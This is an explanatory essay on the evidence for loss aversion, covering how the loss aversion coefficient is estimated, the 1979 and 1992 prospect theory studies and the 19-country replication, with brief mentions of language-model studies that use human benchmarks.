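# Does loss aversion replicate? The evidence on its size, its reliability and its use in experiments on human responses to AI

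## What loss aversion is and what it would mean to replicate it

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight in a decision than a gain of the same size. The usual illustration is a bet on a fair coin in which heads wins $10 and tails loses $10. The average payoff is zero, so someone who cared equally about the two amounts would have no reason to take the bet or turn it down. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky held that most people turn it down, even when the prize is a good deal larger than the stake. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), they reported that most of a sample of undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin flip if they stood to win less than $30. They argued that this was because losing a sum is more unpleasant than winning the same sum is pleasant.

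Loss aversion became one of the best-known ideas in behavioural economics, which uses psychology to study economic decisions. Researchers now disagree about how large the effect is and how much behaviour it can explain, partly because the term covers several claims, some much stronger than others.

### The reference point and the value function

Loss aversion is one component of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. They argued that people judge modest sums as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. Economists had usually described outcomes as states of total wealth, so that a person with wealth W who considers a $20 coin flip is comparing W for certain with an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was psychologically unrealistic.

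The value function turns those gains and losses into subjective value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the form that most researchers still use:

v(x) = x^α  when x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β  when x is a loss

Here x is the change in money from the reference point and v(x) is what that change is worth to the person. The exponents α and β set how sharply the curve bends for gains and for losses, respectively. When they are below 1, the curve flattens with distance from the reference point, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, multiplies every loss. If α and β are equal, a λ of 1 means that a gain and a loss of the same size cancel out. People with a λ above 1 are loss averse, and those with a λ below 1 are loss tolerant. On a graph, a λ above 1 produces a kink at the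 reference point, where the curve is steeper on the loss side than on the gain side.

If α and β are 0.88 and λ is 2.25, a gain of $10 has a value of about 7.6 and a loss of $10 has a value of about −17.1. Leaving aside prospect theory's separate rule for how people weigh probabilities, the prize on a coin flip would need to be about $25 to make up for a possible loss of $10. That is a little more than 2.25 times the loss, because the curve for gains flattens as the prize grows.

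### Where 2.25 came from, and where it went

Those values are the medians that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions and received $25 regardless of their choices, so no one won or lost money on a gamble.

Most of the experiment had little to do with loss aversion, because its 56 main gambles offered only gains or only losses. The students chose between each of these gambles and a series of sure amounts. Six further problems used mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. In four of them, the students set the prize they would need to accept a bet with even chances of winning the prize or losing a fixed sum. The median answers were $61 against a loss of $25, $101 against $50, $202 against $100 and $280 against $150. The ratio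 of prize to loss fell from 2.44 for the smallest loss to 1.87 for the largest, and Tversky and Kahneman summarized the results as people needing a gain at least twice as large as the loss. They got the figure of 2.25 later, by fitting their equations to each student's choices separately and taking the median λ.

Tversky and Kahneman offered their fitted values as a compact description of the data, not as constants of human nature. They wrote that estimating so complex a model is problematic, and they emphasized the qualitative pattern instead. They also defended paying participants a flat fee. In their experience, people paid by results chose much as others did, and the economist Colin Camerer had found the same with several hundred participants. That was a fair defense of the flat fee, at least by the evidence of the time, but the sample was still small and drawn from two selective universities.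 Tversky and Kahneman also published no measure of how much λ varied between the students, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*.

The number was widely used all the same. Brown and colleagues list finance models from 2001 to 2020 whose simulations use 2.25. In an influential model by Barberis, Huang and Santos, investors' loss aversion helps produce a large equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets. Barberis and different co-authors conceded in 2020 that the estimates were almost thirty years old and came from few participants. Legal scholars also took up prospect theory, and Zamir (2012) describes studies that draw lessons from it for a range of legal doctrines. *From nudging to budging* includes loss aversion among the findings that governments could use to decide where and how to regulate companies.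 Popular accounts described loss aversion without the gambles. According to Ethical Systems' *Nudge* page, a summary of the bestseller by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, losing something makes people roughly twice as unhappy as gaining its equivalent makes them happy.

Researchers now use the same figure as a human benchmark for language models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the models' choices with human values of 2.25 and 0.88. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses 2.25 as the human value of λ, but wrongly gives the 1992 experiment's sample as 300 participants. The experiment had 25, which is below the paper's own minimum of 100 for any study that supplies a benchmark.

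### Risk aversion and gambling to avoid a sure loss

Long before prospect theory, economists explained refused bets by risk aversion, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble that pays as much or more on average. People can be risk averse even when they have nothing to lose. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a large majority choose $800 for certain over an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. In prospect theory, this choice follows from the flattening of the curve for gains and a tendency to underweight high probabilities, not from the coefficient λ.

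Someone who turns down a coin flip might therefore be loss averse, risk averse or both. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman separated the two by posing the same problem with and without possible losses. In one problem, students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. They then said how large the prize in a second gamble, with an even chance of losing $50, had to be to make the two equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so an extra $30 of possible loss required an extra $62 of prize. Tversky and Kahneman also posed the problem with $70 added to every outcome, so that students could not lose money. Students now compared an even chance of $50 or $120 with an even chance of $20 or some larger prize, and an extra $29 of prize made up for the $30 taken off the lower outcome. The ratio was about one to one, down from about two to one when losses were possible. In a second pair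 of problems, it fell only from 2.01 to 1.35, so some of what looks like loss aversion there may be ordinary curvature.

More recent evidence points to the same separation. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a real coin flip that won $10 or lost $12. The flip loses $1 on average, but 60% took it. Only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, so a general taste for gambling doesn't explain the result. Among students at the University of Pittsburgh, 28% took the first gamble and 49% took the second. The public was therefore more willing than the students to risk a loss but less willing to gamble over gains, and a difference in general caution could not produce both results.

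Loss aversion does not explain why people gamble to avoid a sure loss, though the two are easily confused. Offered a sure loss of $800 or an 85% chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the gamble loses more on average. Both options are losses, so λ multiplies the value of each and cancels out of the comparison. A person would make the same choice with a λ of 1 or 3. The risk-taking comes from the bend of the curve on the loss side and, again, from the low weight that people give to high probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, all 25 students mostly took risks on loss-only gambles when the chance of loss was even or high, but those choices could not be used to estimate λ.

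In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, people chose between two programmes against an outbreak that was expected to kill 600. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. When the descriptions counted deaths, 78% preferred to gamble rather than accept 400 deaths for certain. This is strong evidence that wording can move the reference point, but within each version all the outcomes are on the same side of it. Brown and colleagues state the general rule that only mixed gambles can identify λ. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a study of choices by language models, gives the same rule.

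### Three claims under one name

Arguments over whether loss aversion is real may be about any of three claims. The first is that the average person gives losses more weight than equal gains in mixed gambles, so that λ is above 1. The second is that λ is about 2. The third and most ambitious is that loss aversion is a general principle that explains behaviour well beyond gambles.

The scope claim made the idea famous. Brown and colleagues list applications to share prices, investors' decisions about when to sell, working hours, trade policy and majority voting, and Chapman and colleagues add tax avoidance and athletic contests. Researchers have also used loss aversion to explain why the owner of a coffee mug asks more for it than a buyer will pay. Kahneman almost certainly had more than bets on coin flips in mind when he called the concept psychology's most significant contribution to behavioural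 economics.

Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. A large, careful study that put the average λ at 1.3 would support the claim about direction but undermine the claim about size. Such a result is realistic, since *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) compares pooled estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, the last of which is not reliably different from 1. The claim about scope is harder to settle using gambles. Even if λ were exactly 2 for money, mug owners might hold out for a high price for some other reason, and a failure to replicate a mug experiment would not change the evidence from gambles. An average can also hide differences between people. Chapman and colleagues found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, which undermines the assumption that nearly everyone is loss averse. They still regard this finding as support for prospect theory's basic idea that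 people treat gains and losses differently.

Which claim matters depends on how the result will be used. Brown and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to pay teachers a bonus in advance and take it back if their pupils' results fall short. To decide how many teachers to recruit, she needs a value for λ, and knowing only that it exceeds 1 is not enough. If she assumes 2.25 and the true figure is 1.3, her trial will probably be too small to detect the effect. She is also relying on the claim about scope, because she assumes that loss aversion measured with coin flips extends to bonuses.

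### What counts as a replication

Replication has several meanings too. A direct replication repeats a study with the same materials and analysis on new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis on new participants with a different design or analysis. A re-analysis uses the original data to check whether the result holds under other reasonable statistical choices. A meta-analysis gathers estimates from many studies under stated rules, calculates their average and spread, and looks for signs of publication bias, which occurs when striking results are published more often than null ones. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, suggest viewing the later studies in a meta-analysis as conceptual replications of the first.

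Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, warn that a direct replication inherits any bias in the original design or analysis. If something about the bets inflates the loss aversion estimate, λ, repeating the experiment with ten thousand people will produce the same inflated λ more precisely. The repeat would be good evidence that the first result was not due to sampling chance, but poor evidence that λ reflects the people rather than the task. A conceptual replication can expose the bias, but if its result differs, researchers still have to work out which of the changes was responsible. Re-analysis cannot fix an unrepresentative sample, and pooling studies does not remove a flaw that most of them share.

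Whether loss aversion replicates also depends on how success is measured. Holzmeister and colleagues describe two common measures. The first is whether the new result is statistically significant in the original direction, and the second is the new effect divided by the old one. Large replication projects in the social sciences have come out at roughly 50% on both. For λ, the effect has to be measured from 1 rather than 0, because a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Suppose an original study reports a λ of 2.25 and a large repeat finds 1.5. The repeat succeeds on significance, but the excess weight on losses has fallen from 1.25 to 0.5, which is 40% of the original. Anyone who had based a model or a trial on the original figure could reasonably say that it had not replicated.

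## How the loss aversion coefficient is calculated from choices

Researchers infer λ from the bets that people accept and refuse, and the estimate depends on what else they assume about those people. Suppose a researcher offers someone a series of coin-flip bets. Heads always wins $6, while the loss on tails rises by $1 with each bet. The person accepts the bet with a $4 loss and refuses the one with a $5 loss.

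The simplest assumption is that value is proportional to the amount of money, so $6 is worth six times as much as $1. The person then accepts a bet if $6 is larger than λ times the loss. Accepting the $4 loss means λ is below 6/4, or 1.5, and refusing the $5 loss means it is above 6/5, or 1.2. A researcher who needs a single number might take the midpoint, 1.35. Smaller steps between the losses would narrow the interval. If further questions showed the person was indifferent at a loss of $4.50, λ would be 6/4.50, or about 1.33.

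### Curvature and probability weights

With a curved value function, the same choices give a lower λ. If both exponents are 0.88, the limits become (6/5)^0.88 and (6/4)^0.88, or about 1.17 and 1.43, with a midpoint of 1.30. A $6 prize is then worth a little less than one and a half times as much as $4, so less loss aversion is needed to explain the same choices. The correction grows with the curvature. With an exponent of 0.5, indifference at $4.50 gives a λ of 1.15.

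The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 why curvature alone, without λ, fails to explain refusals of small bets in the standard economic model, where people care only about their total wealth. *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion* (Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia, 2020) recounts the argument. Suppose people in this model refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. To explain that refusal by curvature, an economist has to assume so much risk aversion that the same people would refuse any coin flip with a possible loss of $100, however large the prize.

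Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which reflects how much the probability counts in the person's choice. If the person is indifferent between taking a mixed gamble and leaving it, the full calculation is:

λ = [w⁺(p) / w⁻(1 − p)] × [u(gain) / u(loss)]

Here p is the chance of winning, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and u is the value of each amount before λ multiplies the loss. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of the theory used the same weighting rule for gains and losses, so the weights cancel for a fair coin. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version allowed separate rules, and their fitted curves give an even chance a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. With those weights and an exponent of 0.88, indifference at $4.50 gives a λ of 1.19, compared with 1.29 without the weights.

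Many researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, use only fair coins and assume that the weights cancel. This assumption is convenient, but it depends on the 1979 rule. If the chances of winning and losing are unequal, the weights matter in either version of the theory.

### Rival definitions and the problem of units

Researchers also disagree about how to define λ. Brown and colleagues set out several definitions. In Kahneman and Tversky's original definition, a person is loss averse if −v(−x)/v(x), the value lost by losing x divided by the value gained by winning x, is above 1 for every amount x. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 definition uses that ratio for one unit of money, −v(−1)/v(1). Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, instead divide the slope of the value curve just below the reference point by its slope just above.

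If the exponents α and β are equal, all three definitions give the same λ. If they differ, the definitions come apart and the 1992 coefficient depends on the currency unit. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.9, and someone is indifferent to a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50. Leaving out probability weights, the calculation in dollars is:

λ = 100^0.8 / 50^0.9 = 39.8 / 33.8 = 1.18

The same calculation in cents is:

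λ = 10,000^0.8 / 5,000^0.9 = 1,585 / 2,134 = 0.74

For the same bet and the same answer, the person counts as loss averse if the amounts are measured in dollars but loss tolerant if they are measured in cents. This is because the 1992 definition compares a loss of one unit with a gain of one unit, which means one dollar in the first case and one cent in the second. With these exponents, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain depends on the amount at stake. It is 0.74 at one cent, passes 1 at about 20 cents and reaches 1.87 at $100.

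By the 1979 definition this person is not loss averse, because the ratio is not above 1 for every amount. Köbberling and Wakker's ratio of slopes falls to zero at the reference point, and it would grow without limit if α were the larger exponent. Their index does not depend on the unit of payment, but it needs a curve whose ratio of slopes approaches a finite number above zero at the reference point. Brown and colleagues point to two remedies, making the exponents equal or using an exponential curve. Without either remedy, a λ estimated in dollars is not comparable with one estimated in yen.

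### Inconsistent answers and a reluctance to gamble

Real participants are less tidy than the person in the example. Someone may refuse a loss of $4 and accept $5 ten minutes later. Most studies therefore present dozens or hundreds of gambles and estimate how the chance of acceptance changes with the prize G and the loss L. A common model is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_G·G − b_L·L))

The coefficients b_G and b_L measure how strongly each dollar of prize and each dollar of loss affect the person's choices, and λ is b_L divided by b_G. If b_G is 1 and b_L is 1.33, the person accepts the flip with a $6 prize half the time when the possible loss is $4.50, about 66% of the time when it is $4 and about 34% of the time when it is $5. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the person's actual answers most likely.

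This model assumes that people refuse bets only because of the amounts, but some may dislike gambling itself or find it easier to say no. Researchers can allow for this by subtracting a constant from the appeal of every gamble. Suppose the person who is indifferent at a loss of $4.50 needs $1 of the $6 prize just to overcome a reluctance to bet. That leaves $5 to balance the loss, so λ falls from 1.33 to 5/4.50, or 1.11. If overcoming the reluctance took $1.50, λ would be 1.

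Testing larger bets can show which account is right, which a single point of indifference cannot, because the constant stays the same as the amounts grow. If value is proportional to money and the prize is $60, a person with a λ of 1.33 and no reluctance would be indifferent at a loss of $45, while a person with a λ of 1.11 and the $1 reluctance would be indifferent at about $53. If a study leaves out the constant, its estimate of λ includes any reluctance to gamble.

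### What response times add

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people also refuse bets because they lean towards "no" before considering the amounts. They used the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In this model, evidence for and against a bet builds up unevenly over time until it reaches an "accept" or "reject" threshold. The amounts, the weight on losses and any fixed reluctance determine the drift rate, which is the average speed and direction of the build-up. The model represents the initial leaning towards "no" as a starting point closer to the "reject" threshold. This leaning matters most in quick decisions, because the amounts have more time to influence slower ones.

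In their first experiment, 49 people from a university's participant pool each answered 200 questions about coin flips, with possible gains and losses from $1 to $10. Participants began with $10, and one gamble, picked at random, counted for real money. They refused 71.5% of the bets. That rate alone is not evidence of a starting bias, because by a simple count, someone who had a λ of 1.5, valued money linearly and chose with perfect consistency would refuse 67 of the 100 different gambles and be indifferent to three more.

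People took 1.30 seconds on average to refuse a bet and 1.72 seconds to accept one. They might have refused faster because the bad bets were easy to judge, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the times for the amounts on offer. Refusals were still more common among the fast decisions. A model with unequal weights and a fixed reluctance, but no starting bias, could not reproduce this pattern.

The full model still weighted losses more than gains, with a group λ of 1.5. The fixed reluctance averaged about zero. The starting point lay, on average, a fifth of the way from neutral to "reject", and removing it from the model worsened the fit far more than removing the unequal weights did. The starting point also explained much better than λ why some people gambled more than others. Individual acceptance rates correlated at 0.88 with the starting point but only 0.11 with λ, which is too weak to distinguish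 from zero in a group of 49. These results suggest that a person's refusal rate, which many studies treat as a measure of λ, mostly reflects the starting point.

Clay, Clithero and colleagues (2017), in *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias*, had reached a different result with the same kind of model. They measured each participant's loss aversion separately and divided the participants into three groups. The most loss-averse group had a lower drift rate than the others in a card game, which suggests that they took in information more slowly, but their starting points were no different. The players did not know the risks in the card game, whereas Zhao and colleagues displayed every amount and fixed the odds at 50–50. The results may differ because the tasks did, and the starting bias may be weaker when people have to work out the odds themselves.

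Brain recordings offer some support for separating the two components. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing loss aversion from a single neural signal*, studied the P3, an electrical response in the brain. It was more sensitive to the size of losses than to the size of gains, which they interpret as a bias in valuation. It was also larger before people made choices that could lose money, which they interpret as a bias in responding. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues shifted the starting point by changing how attractive the gambles were overall, so it is not a fixed trait. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, conclude that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion, because the range of amounts on offer can change them so much.

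### The same people under four methods

Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches*, tested how much estimates of λ depend on the model used. They calculated λ in four ways for each of 686 participants from ten existing datasets, which contained more than 140,000 choices about 50–50 gambles. Two methods fitted a simple version of prospect theory, one by maximum likelihood and one by Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior range of plausible values. The other two were logistic regression and a drift diffusion model.

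The median λ in each dataset did not differ significantly between methods, although a comparison of ten medians per method could easily miss a modest difference. However, about 30% of participants were loss averse by some methods but not by others. The gap between a person's highest and lowest λ averaged 0.76, which is larger than the 0.54 between the overall average λ of 1.54 and the neutral value of 1.

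The two prospect theory methods ranked people almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995. The correlation between maximum likelihood and logistic regression was only 0.69, even though the two models as printed are the same equation in different notation. An intercept in the regression could explain the gap. Abburu and colleagues mention extracting one, though their printed equation has none, and it would absorb a fixed reluctance to gamble that had to be included in λ in the prospect theory models. This is likelier than their own suggestion, that the regression may only approximate a curved value function, because their main analysis used a straight one.

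Curvature mattered less here. When Abburu and colleagues let it vary, the median exponent was 0.50 by one method and 0.42 by the other, far below the usual 0.88, yet the typical person's λ changed by only 0.12 to 0.14. Researchers can have some confidence in a group median from such data, but should hesitate to label any one participant loss averse based on a single model.

### Why the mean exceeds the median

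Researchers can get very different results for a group from the same individual λ values, depending on how they summarize them. λ cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so loss-tolerant people all lie between 0 and 1, while loss-averse people can lie anywhere above 1. For example, someone who weights losses twice as much as gains has a λ of 2, and someone who weights gains twice as much as losses has a λ of 0.5. Their mean λ is 1.25, even though their preferences are equally strong in opposite directions. Averaging the logarithms and converting the result back removes this asymmetry and gives 1.

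A few extreme answers have a stronger effect. Suppose five people consider the coin flip that wins $6 and are indifferent at losses of $12, $6, $4.50, $4 and $1. With straight-line values, their coefficients are 0.5, 1, 1.33, 1.5 and 6. The median is 1.33 and the mean is 2.07. If the most cautious person would risk only 50 cents, that person's λ becomes 12 and the mean rises to 3.27, but the median stays the same. A researcher could also average the five original losses first, which gives $5.50 and a λ of 1.09. People who refuse every bet are harder to include, because their choices set no upper limit on λ. The researcher has to drop them or cap λ, as Abburu and colleagues did at 5 in both prospect theory methods.

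Real data have the same long tail. In interviews with business owners and managers, *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) found that 74% had coefficients above 1 and 30% had coefficients above 3. Zhao and colleagues' group estimate was 1.5, but the average of their individual estimates was 1.88. The 607 published estimates that Brown and colleagues collected are also skewed, with a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97. "The average person" may therefore mean someone in the middle of the group or a mean raised by the few most cautious people.

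### Separating losses from regret

People may also refuse a bet because they expect to feel regret, the discomfort of learning that another choice would have paid more. *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion in decision making* (Posey, Kwasnica and Geier, 2026) reports an experiment designed to study both motives together. Wagner (2026) describes the experiment for Pennsylvania State University in *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy*. The researchers gave 228 people $17 each and asked them to choose repeatedly between two gambles, each with a 75% chance of its better outcome and a 25% chance of its worse one.

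The first gamble stayed the same and always had a possible loss. The second began as the worse of the two and improved each round until it had no possible loss. According to StudyFinds' *Losing Feels Worse Than Winning Feels Good, And Regret Makes It Worse* (2026), a news report on the study, participants faced three such series, each with 15 rounds and a different size of loss. They earned $23 on average.

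People were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the second gamble when they could still lose money on it. The difference was 15 points for women and 8 for men. Posey and colleagues interpret this shift as loss aversion and strong support for prospect theory, but a difference in how often people chose a gamble does not translate directly into a λ.

The estimated coefficient may not reflect a multiplier on losses at all. In Wagner's illustration, people can switch from a gamble that wins or loses $7 to a second one that starts at winning nothing or losing $7. Both outcomes of the second gamble improve by $1 each round. Its average payoff becomes the higher of the two once it offers a win of $6 or a loss of $1. If value is proportional to money and probabilities are unweighted, someone with a λ of 2.25 would be ready to switch sooner, at a win of $4 or a loss of $3, because the first gamble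 carries the bigger loss. Yet Wagner reports that people were very likely to switch as soon as the second gamble could not lose. Prospect theory's value curve has a kink at zero but no sudden drop, so a jump in switching at that point looks more like a separate dislike of any possible loss, however small.

To detect regret, Posey and colleagues showed participants no results after some choices, only the chosen gamble's result after others, and both gambles' results after the rest. When participants saw both results, they could regret either choice. When they saw only their own, they could regret choosing the first gamble but not the second. Anyone who lost $7 on the first knew that the second would have done better, but anyone who chose the second never found out what the first would have paid. The amounts and odds were the same under both kinds of feedback, so λ cannot explain a difference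 in choices between them.

Women were 6 percentage points more likely to avoid a gamble they might regret, while men showed no clear effect. Posey and colleagues conclude that both motives affect choices but that loss aversion has more influence. Many measurements of λ mix the two. For example, participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment flipped the coin only if they had accepted the selected bet, so those who refused never learned whether it would have won. Some may have refused because they wanted to avoid regret, and the model could not separate this motive from others.

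## The 1979 evidence and its replication in 19 countries

Kahneman and Tversky introduced loss aversion in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, but they did not measure it there. They reported how students and university faculty in Israel, Sweden and the United States answered 20 choice problems, with 64 to 141 people answering each. None of the problems combined a possible gain with a possible loss. They based the claim that losses weigh more than gains on a general observation about bets and on earlier research into how people value money.

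### The claim about symmetric bets

Kahneman and Tversky observed that most people find symmetric bets, which offer even chances of winning or losing the same sum, "distinctly unattractive". They added that these bets become less attractive as the sum grows, so people would rather flip a coin for $10 than for $20. They gave no sample size or percentage for either statement.

They used the second statement to derive the shape of the value function. If a bet on a smaller sum y is better than a bet on a larger sum x, and the two sides of the coin get equal weight, then:

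v(y) + v(−y) > v(x) + v(−x)

Setting y to zero makes the left side zero, which leaves v(x) < −v(−x). A loss of x therefore takes away more value than a gain of x adds. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that people dislike symmetric bets, which is the claim that needs evidence. The assumption also covers bets of every size, so it should hold for a coin flip for $5 as well as one for $5,000.

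David Gal and Derek Rucker argue in a 2018 review that small bets test loss aversion better than large ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong quotes the review at length in *the death of behavioral economics*. Refusing to bet $1,000 may be ordinary prudence, because losing that much rent money can do more harm than winning the same amount does good, whereas losing $5 changes almost nobody's circumstances.

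Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary man who cares only about his total wealth and values it by its square root. If he has €1,000, losing €100 lowers his utility by 1.05 times as much as gaining €100 raises it. If he has only €100, the ratio is 2.4. He has no reference point and no λ, yet when the €100 is all he has, he looks slightly more loss averse than the typical student in the 1992 experiment.

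### The earlier studies

Kahneman and Tversky cited a 1974 study by Eugene Galanter and Patricia Pliner for their statement that losing money seems to cause more aggravation than gaining the same amount causes pleasure. The study used cross-modality matching, in which people express the strength of one experience by adjusting another, such as the loudness of a tone. Later writers repeated the statement but usually dropped the source. Yechiam (2018), in *Acceptable losses*, found 105 texts that quoted the sentence in full, only four of which gave the reference.

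The other main source was a 1979 analysis by Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger, who fitted curves to the preferences of 30 business decision makers from five earlier studies. Those studies covered decisions such as drilling for oil, investing in chemicals and bidding for contracts. The sums were the size of company investments, far above the $10 or $20 of a typical laboratory bet. Kahneman and Tversky reported that all but one of the curves were considerably steeper for losses than for gains.

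Yechiam reviewed the early studies and concluded that proponents of loss aversion had over-interpreted them. People gave extra weight to very large losses, but often not to smaller ones. Yechiam also argues that some of the studies had not found loss aversion, and that researchers had systematically misrepresented them as having found it. The samples were also weak. In one of the five studies behind the 1979 analysis, all but one of the participants whose results were published came from the same company.

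Contrary to the harshest of these charges, Kahneman and Tversky described Fishburn and Kochenberger's overall result fairly. In their own summary, Fishburn and Kochenberger reported that curves were generally steeper below the target, which was usually the point of no change, than above it. The median ratio of the slope below to the slope above was about 4.8, more than twice the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated.

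However, a ratio fitted to large sums is weak evidence about small ones. Fishburn and Kochenberger most often found curves that flattened as gains and losses grew. Suppose someone values a gain of x dollars at x^0.5 and a loss of x dollars at −x^0.8 / 100^0.3. Both curves flatten, but the gain curve flattens faster, so a loss weighs (x/100)^0.3 times as much as an equal gain. This ratio is 4.9 at $20,000, close to the median slope ratio, but it is 1 at $100 and only 0.5 at $10. A businessperson with these preferences would be strongly loss averse about an oil well but loss tolerant about a $10 bet.

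The 30 decision makers may not have been like this, but the example shows that their steep curves are compatible with Yechiam's reading. The 1979 evidence supported loss aversion for large business decisions, where ordinary caution about wealth is also a plausible explanation. It did not support the general claim about symmetric bets of any size.

### Repeating the choice problems

In 2019, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated most of the 1979 choice problems on a much larger scale, with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020). About three-quarters were unpaid volunteers recruited through email, social media and similar routes, and the rest came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was broad but did not represent the countries' populations, because the median age was 29 and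 two-thirds had been to university.

Ruggeri and colleagues used 17 of the original 20 problems. They left out two about holidays, partly because a trip to England might appeal more in some countries than in others, and a long one about insurance. Each participant answered all 17 in random order. As in 1979, the money was hypothetical. The team scaled the amounts to local incomes, so a month's income for a typical Israeli household in the original became about a month's income in each country. For Americans, 3,000 Israeli pounds became $6,000.

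Ruggeri and colleagues counted a problem as replicated if the majority preference was statistically significant and in the same direction as before. With all countries pooled, they reported that 16 of 17 problems replicated (94%). One of the 16 had shown no significant preference in 1979 and showed none again. Leaving it out gives 15 of 16, also 94%. By comparison, researchers in a large project published in *Nature* in 2026 found that about half of the social-science findings they retested replicated.

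The rate was lower within individual countries, where the samples were smaller. Of 304 possible results, 247 (81%) were significant in the original direction. The rate varied more between problems (from 15% to 100%) than between countries (from 69% in Chile to 94%).

The effects were also smaller than the originals in 77% of the country-level results. In the one problem that failed to replicate, people chose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65% preferred the larger prize, compared with 51% in the pooled 2019 data. Ruggeri and colleagues did not consider the shrinkage a major concern, because Kahneman and Tversky had built their theory on patterns of choice rather than exact effect sizes. That is reasonable for prospect theory as a whole, but not for a numerical claim such as a λ of 2.25.

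The patterns come from comparing pairs of problems. Of the 13 comparisons, 12 replicated in the pooled data and ten replicated in every country. The three that did not replicate everywhere all concerned the reflection effect, the tendency to play safe with gains but gamble with losses. One of them replicated in only 16% of countries. It compared the failed problem with a version that turned its prizes into losses, and people were almost evenly split on both. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that there was no preference that could reverse. Among the volunteers alone, all 13 comparisons replicated.

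Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the paired answers, against 44% for expected utility theory, the standard economic model. Each comparison involves two problems with two options each, so there are four possible pairs of answers. Expected utility theory allows two of them, and prospect theory allows those two and one more. Random answers would therefore fit prospect theory 75% of the time, which makes the 91% less impressive than it sounds. The stronger evidence is that 47% of the pairs fitted prospect theory alone, when random answers would have produced 25%.

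### Why these problems cannot measure λ

All this is good evidence for prospect theory, but it is not evidence about loss aversion. Ten of the 17 problems offered only gains, so λ never entered the calculation. The other seven offered only losses, and λ cancels out of any such choice. Suppose that option A is a chance p of losing x and option B is a chance q of losing y. In prospect theory, a person chooses A if the first line below is true, and dividing both sides by −λ gives the second:

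w⁻(p) × (−λx^β) > w⁻(q) × (−λy^β)

w⁻(p) × x^β < w⁻(q) × y^β

The second line contains the probability weights and the curvature but not λ. In one of the original problems, people chose between an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a sure loss of 3,000, and 92% chose the gamble. If the curvature β is 0.88, prospect theory predicts this choice whenever the weight on an 80% chance is below 0.78. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for losses puts that weight at about 0.67, so the theory predicts that people will gamble whatever their λ.

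The cancellation depends on the reference point. If people took the sure loss of 3,000 as their starting point, the gamble would be mixed, with a 20% chance of being 3,000 better off and an 80% chance of being 1,000 worse off. λ would then matter. With linear values and unweighted probabilities, the gamble would be worth 600 − 800λ, which is negative for any λ above 0.75. Loss-averse people would therefore accept the sure loss, which almost nobody did.

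One of the loss problems looks like a mixed gamble in the list of questions that Ruggeri and colleagues published, because one option is a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and a "25% chance of 2,000", without the word "losing". Both amounts were losses in the 1979 original. If participants had read the 2,000 as a gain, this option would have offered a smaller loss than the other option, a 25% chance of losing 6,000, and a chance of winning money as well. Most people still chose to risk losing 6,000, as they had in 1979, so they evidently understood both amounts as losses.

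The replication does support the movable reference point that loss aversion requires. In one problem, participants imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. In another, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both problems lead to the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet people were more willing to gamble in the second, and this difference replicated in all 19 countries. They were clearly responding to gains and losses and not just to final wealth. As in the disease problem, though, λ does not affect the choice in either version.

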